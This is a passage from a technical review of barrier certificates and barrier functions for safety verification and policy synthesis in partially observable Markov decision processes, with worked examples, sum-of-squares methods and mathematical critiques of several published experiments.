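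After each action and observation, the agent updates the set by finding the lowest and highest probability that Bayes' rule can give each state, using every belief in the old set and every allowed transition probability. Bovy proves that if the old set contained the true posterior, the new one does too. The proof assumes dynamic uncertainty, independent probabilities for different states and actions, and intervals that do not include zero.

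Storing only an interval for each state would lose information. In one of Bovy's examples, the agent gives states A and B a probability of 0.5 each. A leads to A1 or A2, and B leads to B1 or B2, each with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent's belief in each of the four new states is then between 0.05 and 0.45. These intervals allow a belief of 0.45 in both A1 and A2, a total of 0.9, although the agent was in A with probability only 0.5. Bovy therefore adds linear constraints that link the states, which in this example require the beliefs in A1 and A2 to add up to 0.5.

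The exact bounds are hard to compute because the old belief and the transition probabilities multiply each other in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule. Bovy's fastest method allows the numerator and denominator to use partly different values. The resulting problems are linear, and the set may be too large but never too small. In the 2023 experiments, this method explored an aircraft problem up to 17 steps ahead within an hour.

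The sets can become very wide. In Bovy's example of a mouse in a maze, the first belief is exact and gives one square a probability of 0.8. A later set allows any probability from 0.133 to 1 for that square. A policy that always guards against the worst belief in such a set may have to be extremely cautious.

### When the data give the wrong interval

A certificate is only useful if Θ contains the real probabilities. Engineers usually estimate these probabilities from data, and hidden variables can bias the estimate even when there is plenty. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) studies this problem for controllers that learn from recordings of someone else's behaviour.

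Suppose a road is icy half the time, and hard braking causes a skid with probability 0.5 on ice and 0.1 on a dry road. Human drivers can see the ice. They brake hard in 10% of icy cases and 90% of dry ones. In the recordings, hard braking leads to a skid with probability

(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.14

An automatic controller that cannot see the ice brakes on icy and dry roads alike, so its probability of a skid is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. More recordings would only narrow the interval around 0.14. A certificate for an interval of 0.12 to 0.16 could be mathematically correct and still give no assurance about this controller.

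Jing and Nakahira correct the bias with causal reinforcement learning, a group of methods for estimating how actions affect outcomes when hidden variables influenced both in the recorded data. Depending on the method, this requires further information, such as a measurable stand-in for the hidden variable.

Jing and Nakahira then calculate the probability that the system stays safe until the end of the episode. They consider a process that stops as soon as it becomes unsafe and gives a reward of 1 at the end if it is still safe. The expected reward equals this probability, so existing methods for estimating rewards can estimate it. The controller uses the probability to restrict its actions. Jing and Nakahira prove that, under certain starting conditions, a suitable action is always available and the probability of long-term safety stays at or above a chosen level 1 − ε.

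Unlike the 2018 certificate, this guarantee limits the probability of becoming unsafe at any point in the remaining time, and it requires no intervals. In simulations, Jing and Nakahira found that earlier methods' guarantees could fail when the recordings were biased in this way.

Their method does not keep a belief about the hidden variable. They assume that the hidden variable is independent of the past given the current visible state. This could be reasonable for patches of ice that a car meets at random, but it is false for the machine. A fault now makes a fault at the next step more likely, and earlier alarms and silences give information about the fault that the latest one does not.

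## How are certificates computed, and how tight have they been?

The machine's certificate could be found by hand with a guess and a quadratic inequality, but a POMDP with more states needs a computer. The user picks a form for B, usually a polynomial of fixed degree in the belief, and a solver searches for coefficients that satisfy the three conditions of the 2018 theorem. When B is a polynomial, each condition requires some polynomial to be non-negative on some set. Deciding this is NP-hard in general, so Ahmadi and colleagues replace it with a stricter requirement that is much easier to check.

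### Sums of squares

The stricter requirement is that the polynomial equals a sum of squares of other polynomials, so it can never be negative. For example, when the agent drives and hears an alarm, the machine's certificate requires 0.3x² − 0.118x + 0.034 ≥ 0. This holds for every x because the polynomial is about 0.3(x − 0.197)² + 0.022.

Every non-negative polynomial in one variable is a sum of squares, but with more variables there are exceptions. Hilbert proved in 1888 that they exist, and Motzkin's work in the 1960s began to supply explicit ones, as Ahmadi and Majumdar (2017), in *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization*, recount. (This is Amir Ali Ahmadi, not the Mohamadreza Ahmadi of the 2018 paper.)

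To search for the squares, a solver writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z is the vector of all monomials up to half the polynomial's degree and Q is a symmetric matrix of numbers called the Gram matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. In the example, z = (1, x), and Q has the rows (0.034, −0.059) and (−0.059, 0.3).

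Polynomials of higher degree have many Gram matrices. For x⁴ − x² + 1, z is (1, x, x²), and the term −x² can come from x · x, from 1 · x² or partly from each. If it all comes from x · x, Q has −1 on its diagonal and is not positive semidefinite. If it all comes from 1 · x², Q gives the sum of squares (x² − 1/2)² + 3/4.

Searching through these possibilities is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem that algorithms can solve to any accuracy in polynomial time. The polynomial's coefficients may also be unknown, as long as they enter linearly, so a solver can search for B and its proof at the same time.

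### Restricting an inequality to a set

A certificate only has to work for genuine beliefs, where x lies between 0 and 1. When the agent drives with θ = 0.05 and hears silence, the condition on the machine's certificate becomes

−0.15x² + 1.434x + 0.708 ≥ 0

This holds for every genuine belief, but at x = −1 the left side is −0.876, so the polynomial is not a sum of squares. The proof has to use the fact that x(1 − x) ≥ 0 for genuine beliefs:

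−0.15x² + 1.434x + 0.708 = 1.284x² + 0.708 + 1.434 · x(1 − x)

Every term on the right is non-negative when x is between 0 and 1. The factor 1.434 is a multiplier. In general, a multiplier can be any sum-of-squares polynomial. To prove that p ≥ 0 wherever g₁, …, g_m are all non-negative, the solver looks for sums of squares s₀, …, s_m with

p = s₀ + s₁g₁ + … + s_m g_m

A theorem by Putinar guarantees that such a proof exists if p is strictly positive on the set and the set meets a condition slightly stronger than being closed and bounded. The usual description of the set of beliefs meets this condition. The multipliers may need a high degree, though, so a search with a fixed degree can still fail.

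Unknown probabilities work in the same way. If θ remains a variable, the condition for a drive and an alarm is F(x, θ) ≥ 0, where

F(x, θ) = (0.4 − 2θ)x² + (10.12θ − 0.624)x + 0.44 − 8.12θ

At x = 0 this is negative for any θ above about 0.054, so the proof must use the interval. F is linear in θ, which gives

F(x, θ) = [(0.05 − θ) · F(x, 0.02) + (θ − 0.02) · F(x, 0.05)] / 0.03

Both F(x, 0.02) and F(x, 0.05) are sums of squares in x, and the factors in front of them are non-negative for θ between 0.02 and 0.05, so one identity covers the whole interval.

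### The program for all three conditions

The belief update is a fraction S/R, where S is the list of numerators and R is their common denominator. If B has degree d in the belief, B(t, S/R) contains powers of R up to R^d in its denominators. Multiplying the whole condition by R^d removes these denominators and preserves the inequality because R is positive for genuine beliefs.

With multipliers added, the solver must make each of the following a sum of squares:

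1. B(t*, b) − p(b) · (b(q) − λ) − s₁, for each unsafe state q
2. −B(0, b₀) − s₂, for the starting belief b₀
3. R^d · [B(t − 1, b) − B(t, S/R)] − Σ_i p_i(b, θ) · (θ_i − l_i)(u_i − θ_i), for each step, action and observation

The polynomials p and p_i are multipliers, s₁ and s₂ are positive constants that make the inequalities strict, and each θ_i is an unknown probability with interval [l_i, u_i]. For a single starting belief, the second item is a number that must not be negative.

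To restrict the first and third items to genuine beliefs, the user replaces the last entry of b with one minus the sum of the others, then subtracts another multiplier times b(q) for every state q. With λ fixed, all the unknown coefficients enter linearly, so the problem is convex. The user can find the best provable λ by solving the problem for different values of λ.

The program printed in the 2018 paper differs from this one in several ways. For example, it doesn't constrain b to genuine beliefs, so it would reject the certificate above in the case of silence. Omitting these constraints makes the search harder but doesn't make its results unsound.

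The sign of the multipliers for θ is a more serious problem. The printed condition subtracts p_i · (l_i − θ_i)(u_i − θ_i), which is negative inside the interval and positive outside it. The condition therefore prevents B from increasing when θ is outside its interval but may allow an increase when θ is inside.

The multiplier for the unsafe set also has the opposite sign. The printed condition makes B positive where the belief is at most λ, so a certificate would prove that every run ends *above* λ. This is wrong for an upper limit on the belief in a fault, but correct when the belief must be at least λ, as in the paper's experiment, where a rover must become confident about two rocks. The 2019 follow-up has the same sign, and its machine-teaching example also requires a high belief.

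When there are several unsafe states, the printed condition sums their multiplier terms in one expression. Even with the right sign, this proves B positive only where the beliefs in all the unsafe states exceed λ at once. With two unsafe states and λ = 0.6, the two beliefs cannot both exceed λ, so the constant function B = −1 satisfies every condition, whatever the system does. The program needs a separate condition for each unsafe state.

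The printed version also treats time as a variable in the sums of squares, although only integer values of t matter. Substituting each value of t removes time from the Gram matrices and lets the solver choose new coefficients for every step. The factor 3^t in the machine's certificate, which is not a polynomial in t, then becomes a constant at each step.

### How large does the program get?

For a polynomial of degree 2k in n variables, the Gram matrix has C(n + k, k) rows, one for each monomial of degree up to k. With 16 variables, this gives 153 rows at degree 4 and 4,845 at degree 8. The larger matrix has about 11.7 million distinct entries.

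Clearing the denominator doubles the degree, because R^d · B(t − 1, b) has degree 2d in the belief. Certificates of degree 2 and 4 therefore lead to polynomials of degree 4 and 8. If transition probabilities are unknown, R is also linear in them, so the total degree can reach 3d and each unknown probability adds a variable. Each combination of step, action and observation also has its own Gram matrix.

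Ahmadi and Majumdar give the example of a polynomial of degree 4 in 50 variables, whose Gram matrix contains 879,801 unknowns. In 2017, they considered a problem of this size far too large to solve. For polynomials of degree 4 or 6 without special structure, they put the practical limit at roughly a dozen variables.

### A cheaper test

Ahmadi and Majumdar therefore proposed searching only diagonally dominant Gram matrices, in which each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Every symmetric matrix with this property is positive semidefinite, so a polynomial with such a Gram matrix is a sum of squares. They call such a polynomial a diagonally dominant sum of squares, or DSOS. Diagonal dominance can be written as linear inequalities, so the search becomes a linear program, which solvers handle much faster and more reliably.

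A certificate found in this way is as valid as any other, but the search can miss certificates. For example, it rejects the polynomial 0.3x² − 0.118x + 0.034 because the diagonal entry in the first row of its Gram matrix, 0.034, is smaller than the magnitude of the off-diagonal entry, 0.059.

The result also depends on the units. With y = 3x, the rows become about (0.034, −0.020) and (−0.020, 0.033), and the polynomial passes. In a variant called SDSOS, the solver chooses the scaling, but this requires a second-order cone program, which is somewhat harder to solve. Every DSOS polynomial is SDSOS and every SDSOS polynomial is a sum of squares, as *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019) explains.

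### When rounding breaks the proof

Solvers work with rounded numbers, so the Gram matrix they return reproduces the polynomial only approximately. It may also have a slightly negative eigenvalue and so not be positive semidefinite. The output is therefore strong evidence that a certificate exists, but not a proof.

A margin in the smallest eigenvalue of Q can repair this. Suppose no coefficient of zᵀQz differs from the intended one by more than ε, and Q has N rows. We can correct the coefficients exactly by changing each entry of Q by at most ε, which lowers its smallest eigenvalue by at most Nε. The proof is therefore valid if the smallest eigenvalue of Q is at least Nε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, this threshold is about 0.0000015 with 153 rows and 0.00005 with 4,845. We must also bound the error in the eigenvalue calculation or use exact arithmetic.

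Multipliers need the same check, because the argument is invalid if a multiplier becomes negative. Ahmadi and colleagues report no such check for any of their belief certificates.

### The Mars rover experiment

The 2018 experiment uses a version of RockSample, a standard test problem for POMDP methods. A rover moves on a four-by-four grid with two rocks at known positions. Each rock is good or bad, and the rover can check a rock from a distance with a noisy sensor or drive to it and sample it. Sampling a good rock earns 10 points, sampling a bad one loses 10, and leaving the grid on the right earns 10. The rover may fall off a sand dune from three slippery squares at the bottom of the grid.

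Rock 1 was good and rock 2, near the bottom, was bad. Ahmadi and colleagues used the DSOS method to search for barrier certificates of degree one to three and for the highest λ they could certify for the rover's belief in the rocks' true types.

In Case I, the rover checks the rocks from its starting square until it is confident enough and then drives to the goal. The sensor is right with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and the policy assumes 0.2. The quantity to bound is the product of the belief that rock 1 is good and the belief that rock 2 is bad. The belief in a slippery square must also stay at or below 0.1.

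In Case II, the rover first drives closer to the rocks. The sensor is right with a probability between 0.32 and 0.42, the policy assumes 0.42, and each rock has its own bound. For comparison, the researchers computed worst-case values with the probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm.

| Quantity | Step | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case I, both rocks | 10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
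| Case I, both rocks | 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Case II, rock 1 good | 10 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Case II, rock 2 bad | 20 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

If the reported values are accurate, the certificates improve quickly as the degree increases. At degree three, they come within 0.04 to 0.11 of the values from model checking. The paper does not report running times or the number of variables in the certificates.

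The sensor probabilities are odd. If a sensor can report only "good" or "bad" and is right 20% of the time, a rover that knows this should believe the opposite of each reading. A correct reading then lowers its belief in the true type from 0.5 to 0.2. A sensor that is right only 10% of the time is even more informative, so an accuracy of 0.2 is the worst value in the interval.

For the same reason, the sensor is less useful in Case II. At an accuracy of 0.42, the wrong reading is about 1.4 times as likely as the right one, while at 0.2 it is four times as likely. The rover therefore gets less informative readings when it drives closer, although the paper describes a sensor that improves at short range.

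### Can every sequence of readings lead to the truth?

The theorem covers every observation sequence, including misleading ones. Suppose the rover assigns a probability of 0.5 to each possible type of rock 1 and its sensor has an accuracy of 0.2. One misleading reading lowers its belief in the true type to 0.2, and a second lowers it to about 0.06. A lower bound of 0.84 can't hold after those readings.

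Better sensors, more careful policies and more checking cannot guarantee a higher belief than the rover had at the start. The rocks never change type, so the average belief over all histories stays at its initial value.

The paper doesn't state the rover's starting belief. If each rock was equally likely to be good or bad at first, the highest possible guarantee is 0.5 for one rock and 0.25 for both together. For the bound of 0.89 to hold after every history, the rover would have to start at least 89% sure that rock 2 was bad.

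The table must therefore describe something else. It may show an average over runs in which rock 1 is good and rock 2 is bad. This average does rise as the rover checks the rocks, and model checkers can compute it. Alternatively, the certificates may have covered only some of the possible readings. Either result could be useful, but neither follows from the theorem, because its third condition must hold for every observation.

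### The advertising example

In the 2019 follow-up, Ahmadi and colleagues computed a set containing every belief that a broadcaster showing advertisements during a live stream could reach about a viewer's interest. That interest is low, medium or high, and the broadcaster sees only whether the number of likes is low, medium or high. The broadcaster starts with a belief of one third in each level of interest and shows advertisements when the combined belief in low and medium interest is above 0.5. They asked whether the broadcaster could ever become certain that interest is high.

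In simulations, the belief never reached a probability of 1 for high interest. The degree-one enclosure still contained that belief, while the degree-three enclosure excluded it. A higher-degree enclosure can therefore establish a fact that a lower-degree one does not.

However, this fact follows directly from the model. Every transition has a probability of at least 0.1, and even a viewer with low interest produces a high number of likes with probability 0.0046, so no observation can completely rule out low or medium interest.

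We can also calculate a sharper limit by hand. The updated belief in high interest is a ratio of two linear functions with a positive denominator, so it is highest when the broadcaster was certain of one level beforehand. The worst case is certainty of high interest, no advertisement and many likes:

0.7 × 0.3937 / (0.1 × 0.0046 + 0.2 × 0.1106 + 0.7 × 0.3937) ≈ 0.924

After the first step, the belief in high interest can never exceed this value, whatever the policy.

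The search for the enclosure is also computationally difficult because its conditions multiply the unknown function V by an unknown multiplier p, which makes the problem bilinear and nonconvex. Ahmadi and colleagues fixed p in advance, which makes the problem convex and tractable but can exclude enclosures that need a different p.

### The privacy application

Ahmadi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Verification in POMDPs via Barrier Certificates*, studied a company that wants to hide its inventory level from a competitor. The secret levels are low and high; the third is normal. The competitor sees which of two purchasing actions the company takes. The competitor's combined belief in the secret levels must never exceed a limit γ.

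When the competitor sees only the actions, the belief update is linear and a certificate can be a quadratic function of the belief. The researchers reported finding a certificate for γ = 0.85 in about 2.6 seconds, and the lowest limit they could certify was 0.42.

The limit of 0.85 holds in their model. The secret belief is below 0.85 before the second purchase and can't exceed 0.8225 from then on. But 0.42 is impossible, because after either type of purchase the probability of the normal level is at most 0.35. The secret belief is therefore at least 0.65 after the first purchase.

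A possible explanation is that the printed starting probabilities, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, add up to only 0.5. If the solver used them unchanged, each number in the calculation was half what it should have been, and half of 0.8225 is about 0.41.

In a second experiment, the competitor also sees whether the interval between purchases is short or long. It now updates its belief with Bayes' rule, so the belief sums to one from the first step on.

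| Degree of B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified limit γ | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Time in seconds | 5.4 | 8.4 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 27.1 |

These limits cannot be right for the printed model either. Suppose we double the starting probabilities so that they add up to one, and the company then takes the second purchasing action twice, with a long interval each time. The competitor's secret belief rises to 0.92 after the first step and 0.94 after the second, above every limit in the table. These actions produce two long intervals about 30% of the time.

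The only certificate printed for this experiment, which has degree two, also fails the requirement that a certificate be negative at the start. It is positive for every belief, because its constant term is 9.2633 and its negative terms subtract at most about 6.5.

The cause might be a misprint in the model, an error in the code or an inaccurate answer from the solver. Computing two steps of the belief update would have exposed the problem. Anyone with a numerical certificate can run a similar test by simulating a few bad sequences and evaluating B along them. The test can prove that something is wrong, but not that the certificate is valid.

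### Larger and newer computations

Most recent work on computing certificates concerns physical systems rather than beliefs. *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025) studies systems whose dynamics are known only through measurements. The unknown dynamics therefore enter the program as variables, much as unknown probabilities do in an uncertain POMDP.

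The first formulation has n² + nm + 2n + m variables for a system with n state variables and m inputs. With one input, that means 11 variables for a two-dimensional system and 41 for a five-dimensional one. The computation was intractable beyond two dimensions. A modified formulation produced a degree-five certificate for a five-dimensional system, using TSSOS, a program for sparse polynomial optimization, on 16 GB of memory.

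Sparsity means each constraint involves only a few variables, so a solver can use several small Gram matrices, one for each group of related variables. With 16 variables at degree 8, the matrix for a group of four has 70 rows instead of 4,845. *Practical Semialgebraic Optimization via Sparse Sample-Based Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026) restates a theorem that such grouped proofs exist for any strict lower bound, if the groups overlap in a suitable way. It adds that basic sparsity still leaves a bottleneck in the linear system the solver must handle.

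The 2019 follow-up suggests sparsity as a direction for future work, but Bayes' rule makes it hard to use. The denominator R sums the contributions of all states that could have produced the observation, so it usually links every variable to every other. Sparsity is more promising when observations reveal part of the state. For instance, the Mars rover sees its own position, so only its beliefs about the rocks need to appear together.

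Computing a certificate that bounds a probability requires the average of B at the next step. For polynomial systems with uniform or Gaussian noise, Chen and colleagues calculate this average from standard formulas for the moments of the noise. They fix α before each search because it would otherwise multiply the unknown B and make the problem bilinear.

For a belief, the average is over observations, and each observation z has its own denominator R_z, which is also its probability. The probability cancels the denominator if B is linear, but if B has degree d, a factor of R_z^(d−1) remains in the denominator for each observation. Multiplying through by all these factors raises the degree quickly. A certificate of degree 3 leads to a polynomial of degree 7 with two observations and degree 23 with ten.

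*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* shows that, for a class of randomly disturbed continuous-time systems, the certificate can be a polynomial whenever the required probability of safety holds with a strict margin. If the system itself is also polynomial, a sum-of-squares program can find the certificate, though the program may be very large.

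Another approach separates finding a certificate from checking it. Neural networks can learn a candidate, which the user must then verify. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) gives a large language model a description of a continuous-time system and its starting and unsafe sets, and the model proposes a polynomial certificate. A sum-of-squares program then tests the proposal, so a wrong guess wastes time but does not produce a false proof.

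Fixing the certificate B first helps because Ren and Zhao use a flexible condition in which an unknown polynomial multiplies B. Searching for both at once is a bilinear, NP-hard problem, but once B is given, finding the polynomial is a convex problem. They report a speedup of several orders of magnitude over numerical methods and better results than a specialized neural model.

To create each training example, they first pick a random polynomial B, then build a system whose velocity is the negative gradient of B plus a component along the surfaces where B is constant. B cannot increase in such a system, so it is a valid certificate.

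The benefit would be smaller for the 2018 belief program, which is already convex for a fixed λ. A correct guess would remove the unknown coefficients of B, but checking it would still require large Gram matrices. Training examples would also be harder to produce, because Bayes' rule determines the form of the belief update, so it cannot be chosen freely to suit a given B.

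## Does the method produce a policy or only check one?

A certificate proves that a limit holds but does not choose actions. Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, object that barrier certificates can check a given policy but cannot be used for synthesis, the construction of a policy that meets a requirement. In their 2019 follow-up, Ahmadi and colleagues name a synthesis algorithm as future work and suggest starting from methods for designing switching sequences in hybrid systems. They also mention barrier functions, which most later work on safe control in belief space has used.

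### Every action, the chosen action or some action

The third condition of the 2018 theorem says that B must not increase in a step. It has three versions, depending on which actions it covers:

- B does not increase under any action.
- B does not increase under the action that a given policy picks at the current belief.
- At each belief there is at least one action under which B does not increase, whatever θ and the observation turn out to be.

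The first two versions are for verification. The third is for synthesis, because an agent that always takes one of the qualifying actions is following a safe policy.

Suppose the machine has a third action, "overdrive", under which a working machine fails with probability 0.3 and a faulty one stays faulty. The predicted fault probability is 0.3 + 0.7x, so one overdrive and an alarm take the belief from 0.05 to about 0.60. Repeated overdrives with alarms take it towards 1. The limit of 0.22 therefore no longer holds under every policy, and neither does any other limit below 1 that must hold at all times.

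Barring "overdrive" restores the limit of 0.22, because the agent can then only drive or reset, and the certificate 3^t(x − 0.22) already covers every choice between the two. An engineer can use the 2018 theorem to find a safe set of actions by deleting some actions, searching for a certificate, and trying again with a different set if the search fails. The number of sets to try grows from seven with three actions to 1,023 with ten.

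Deleting actions is crude, because an action may be safe at some beliefs and dangerous at others. With a limit of 0.2, any action set that contains "drive" fails, since three drives with alarms take the belief to 0.204. Only "reset" on its own passes. But a drive from a belief of 0.179 or less can't take it above 0.2, and a reset from any belief up to 0.2 leads to at most 0.075. So an agent that drives when the belief is at most 0.179 and resets when it is higher also meets the limit, provided it uses the correct belief.

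Finding a policy together with its certificate is harder than checking a given policy. When the policy is fixed, the search for a certificate is convex. When the policy is also unknown, the search may not be convex, because one function can be non-increasing under "drive" and another non-increasing under "reset" while their average increases under both.

With a fixed t*, dynamic programming solves the synthesis problem in principle. Start with W(t*, x) = x − λ and work backwards:

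W(t − 1, x) = min over actions a of the max over θ and z of W(t, f_a(x, θ, z))

If W is negative at the start, an agent that always takes the minimizing action meets the limit at t*. W is also a certificate for that policy, but computing W means solving the planning problem over all beliefs.

### One certificate for each region

For a given policy, the 2019 follow-up has its own theorem. The user looks for a separate function B_i for each region i of the policy, where the active action is a_i. The printed conditions are:

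1. B_i(t*, b) > 0 for every unsafe belief b in region i.
2. B_i(0, b₀) < 0 for the starting belief b₀ and every i.
3. B_i(t, f_{a_i}(b, z)) ≤ B_i(t − 1, b) for every belief b in region i, every observation z and every step t up to t*.

The theorem concludes that no run is unsafe at time t*. This is false when a run can cross from one region to another.

A counterexample needs only two states, one safe and one unsafe, and observations that carry no information. Once the system enters the unsafe state, it never leaves. Let x be the believed probability that the system is unsafe. The first action moves a safe system to the unsafe state with probability 1/3, so x becomes 1/3 + 2x/3. The second does so with probability 3/4, so x becomes 3/4 + x/4. The policy takes the first action when x is below 0.5 and the second otherwise.

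From x = 0.4, the belief goes to 0.6 and then to 0.9. With λ = 0.8 and t* = 2, the policy is unsafe. Let B₁ be −1 everywhere. Let B₂ be −1 up to x = 0.4, rise linearly to 1 at x = 0.5, and stay at 1 after that.

| Printed condition | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive at unsafe beliefs in its region | No belief below 0.5 is unsafe | Equals 1 |
| Negative at x = 0.4 | Equals −1 | Equals −1 |
| No increase from beliefs in its region | Constant | Stays at 1 |

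Both functions meet all the conditions. They fail to detect the danger because the run starts under B₁, which has no unsafe beliefs to exclude, and ends under B₂, which is already positive when the run enters its region.

The published proof takes a weighted average of the functions and adds the inequalities for all regions as if they all held at the same belief. But each belief lies in only one region, so only one inequality applies there. Ahmadi and colleagues repeat the theorem and its proof in the 2020 journal version.

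The missing condition concerns steps that cross between regions. Whenever b is in region i and the next belief is in region j, we need

B_j(t, f_{a_i}(b, z)) ≤ B_i(t − 1, b)

In the counterexample, the step from 0.4 to 0.6 violates this condition because it raises the value from −1 to 1. With the condition added, the value of whichever function applies never increases along a run, so the original argument works again. The combined certificate equals B_i on region i, so no averaging is needed, and the second condition needs to hold only for the region containing b₀.

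The corrected theorem works for the machine under the policy "drive while x is below 0.1, otherwise reset". For a limit of 0.2, we can use B₁ = −1 where the agent drives and B₂ = max(−1, 100x − 19) where it resets. Driving from below 0.1 gives an x of at most 0.173, where both functions equal −1. Resetting gives an x of at most 0.137, even if a fault was certain beforehand, so both functions again equal −1. Above 0.2, B₂ is greater than 1.

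A related theorem in the follow-up, for enclosing the beliefs reachable under a fixed policy, has a different flaw. It requires the starting belief to lie in every region, which is impossible for a policy with more than one region because the regions do not overlap.

### The machine-teaching experiment

Ahmadi and colleagues applied the theorem for a fixed policy in a 2019 experiment on machine teaching. A teacher shows examples to a learner, who moves between 16 hypotheses in a four-by-four grid and prefers nearby ones. The teacher has 16 examples to choose from, and the learner answers each with one of two labels. The belief in the target hypothesis must be at least λ after τ examples.

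The researchers compared two teaching algorithms. Myopic picks the example that leaves the target ranked as high as possible among the learner's remaining hypotheses, assuming the worst answer. Ada-L guides the learner through intermediate hypotheses closer to the target. The learner started at square (1, 1). For each algorithm, they began with τ = 16 and lowered it until they could no longer find a certificate of degree two.

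| Target | Required belief | Myopic | Ada-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0.6 | 9 examples | Not reported |
| (3, 3) | 0.8 | 11 examples | 6 examples |
| (3, 3) | 0.9 | Not reported | 7 examples |
| (3, 4) | 0.55 | 15 examples | Not reported |
| (3, 4) | 0.8 | No certificate found | 9 examples |
| (3, 4) | 0.9 | Not reported | 10 examples |

They concluded that Myopic performs poorly and that Ada-L is guaranteed to converge. But the sum-of-squares program they used has no condition on crossings between regions. It also drops the starting condition for every region that does not contain the starting belief, so the constant function 1 passes every test there. Only the function for the starting region restricts anything, and it covers only runs that stay in that region, in which the teacher shows the same example every time.

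The conditions printed in the paper prove nothing about a useful teaching sequence, because such a sequence changes examples. The code may have contained further conditions, but the paper doesn't mention any. The paper's simulated teaching sequences also favor Ada-L and are better evidence for it. They support the ranking of the two algorithms on these two tasks but not a guarantee of convergence.

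It is also unclear what information the belief in this experiment includes. The teacher sees the learner's current hypothesis at each iteration. If the belief included the hypothesis, it would always be 0 or 1, so requirements of 0.8 and 0.9 would be equivalent. The reported number of examples differs between them, which suggests that the certificates used a belief without the hypothesis. The teacher's choices would then depend on information missing from the belief, but the theorem assumes that the policy is a function of the belief alone.

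### Choosing actions with a barrier function

A barrier function h has the opposite sign from a certificate and is non-negative exactly on the safe set. If the machine's fault probability x must not exceed a limit λ, the simplest choice is h(x) = λ − x, the remaining margin. An engineer can write this function down from the definition of the safe set, without solving a polynomial optimization problem.

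Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, use h to decide which actions an agent may take. In their inequality, each step may use up only part of the margin:

h(b_{t+1}) − h(b_t) ≥ −α(h(b_t))

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) < r for every positive r. In the simplest case, α(r) = α₀r for a constant α₀ between 0 and 1. The margin after t steps is then at least (1 − α₀)^t times the initial margin, so it never becomes negative.

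The machine's certificate is a special case. With h(x) = 0.22 − x and α₀ = 2/3, the inequality becomes x′ ≤ (x + 0.44)/3, the condition the certificate had to satisfy for every action. To synthesize a policy, the agent needs only one action that satisfies it at each step.

A smaller α₀ makes the agent more cautious. For a limit of 0.2, with the highest failure rates and an alarm assumed at the next step, the rules are:

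| Largest share of the margin a step may use | Beliefs at which the agent may drive |
|---|---|
| 2/3 | None |
| 0.8 | Up to 0.150 |
| 0.9 | Up to 0.170 |
| All of it | Up to 0.179 |

In each case, "reset" qualifies at every belief up to 0.2, so the agent always has a safe action. In the last row, the only requirement is that the next belief be safe.

Ahmadi and colleagues also claim that the inequality is necessary, meaning that every set the system never leaves has a barrier function. This is false under their definition, which makes the barrier function h zero on the boundary of the set and positive inside it. A counterexample is a system that moves every point in the interval [0, 1] to 0. The system never leaves the interval, but from any interior point h drops from a positive value to zero in one step, which violates the inequality. The proof that the inequality is sufficient for safety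 does not depend on this claim.

The method applies to a team of robots that share all their observations without noise or delay and maintain one joint belief. At each step, a central program computes the next belief for each joint action, discards the actions that violate the inequality, and picks the remaining action with the highest immediate reward. When there are several requirements, using the minimum of their barrier functions enforces all of them, and using the maximum enforces at least one. The researchers tested the method in a detailed simulation of different kinds of robots exploring together.

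The program can also filter an existing policy by picking the safe action whose immediate reward is closest to that of the proposed action. However, two very different actions can have the same reward. If a faulty step carries a penalty of 10 units under either action, "drive" and "reset" have the same immediate reward, so the filter might choose "reset" even when the policy proposes "drive" and driving is safe. A simple remedy is to keep the proposed action whenever it passes the safety check.

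A more serious problem is that the algorithm computes a single next belief for each action, although the next belief depends on an observation that has not arrived yet. After two drives with alarms, x is 0.192. If the machine drives again, x falls to 0.041 if no alarm sounds and rises to 0.204 if one does. A filter that checked only the case without an alarm would allow the drive, and x could then exceed the limit of 0.2.

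To be safe, the filter must check every observation. Three robots with five actions and four observations each have 125 joint actions and 64 joint observations, which gives 8,000 possible next beliefs at every step. If the model is uncertain, the filter must also check the worst θ for each of these beliefs.

A year later, *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications* (2020) extended the approach to requirements written in distribution temporal logic, a formal language for properties of beliefs over time.

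### When no action qualifies

An h that is easy to write down can leave the filter with no safe action to choose. An engineer can define the safe set as all beliefs with x ≤ 0.06, and the machine starts inside it at 0.05. But a reset followed by an alarm takes the belief to 0.062, and the other actions are worse, so no action is guaranteed to keep the belief in the set. The filter could still pick the least dangerous action, but it could no longer guarantee safety.

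The failure can also come later. A car 10 metres from a wall has not crashed yet, but if it needs 20 metres to stop, no action will prevent a crash. A filter that looks one step ahead and counts every position short of the wall as safe may let the car get into this situation.

A valid barrier function must therefore describe a set in which the agent can always stay, not just the beliefs that are acceptable now. For the car, this set excludes positions too close to the wall for its current speed. For a POMDP, it excludes every belief from which, whatever the agent does, some sequence of observations leads to an unacceptable belief. Finding that set is again a hard problem over the whole belief space. A verification method can help, because certifying one cautious backup policy, such as always resetting, identifies beliefs from which a safe action will remain available.

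### Filters for robots with continuous controls

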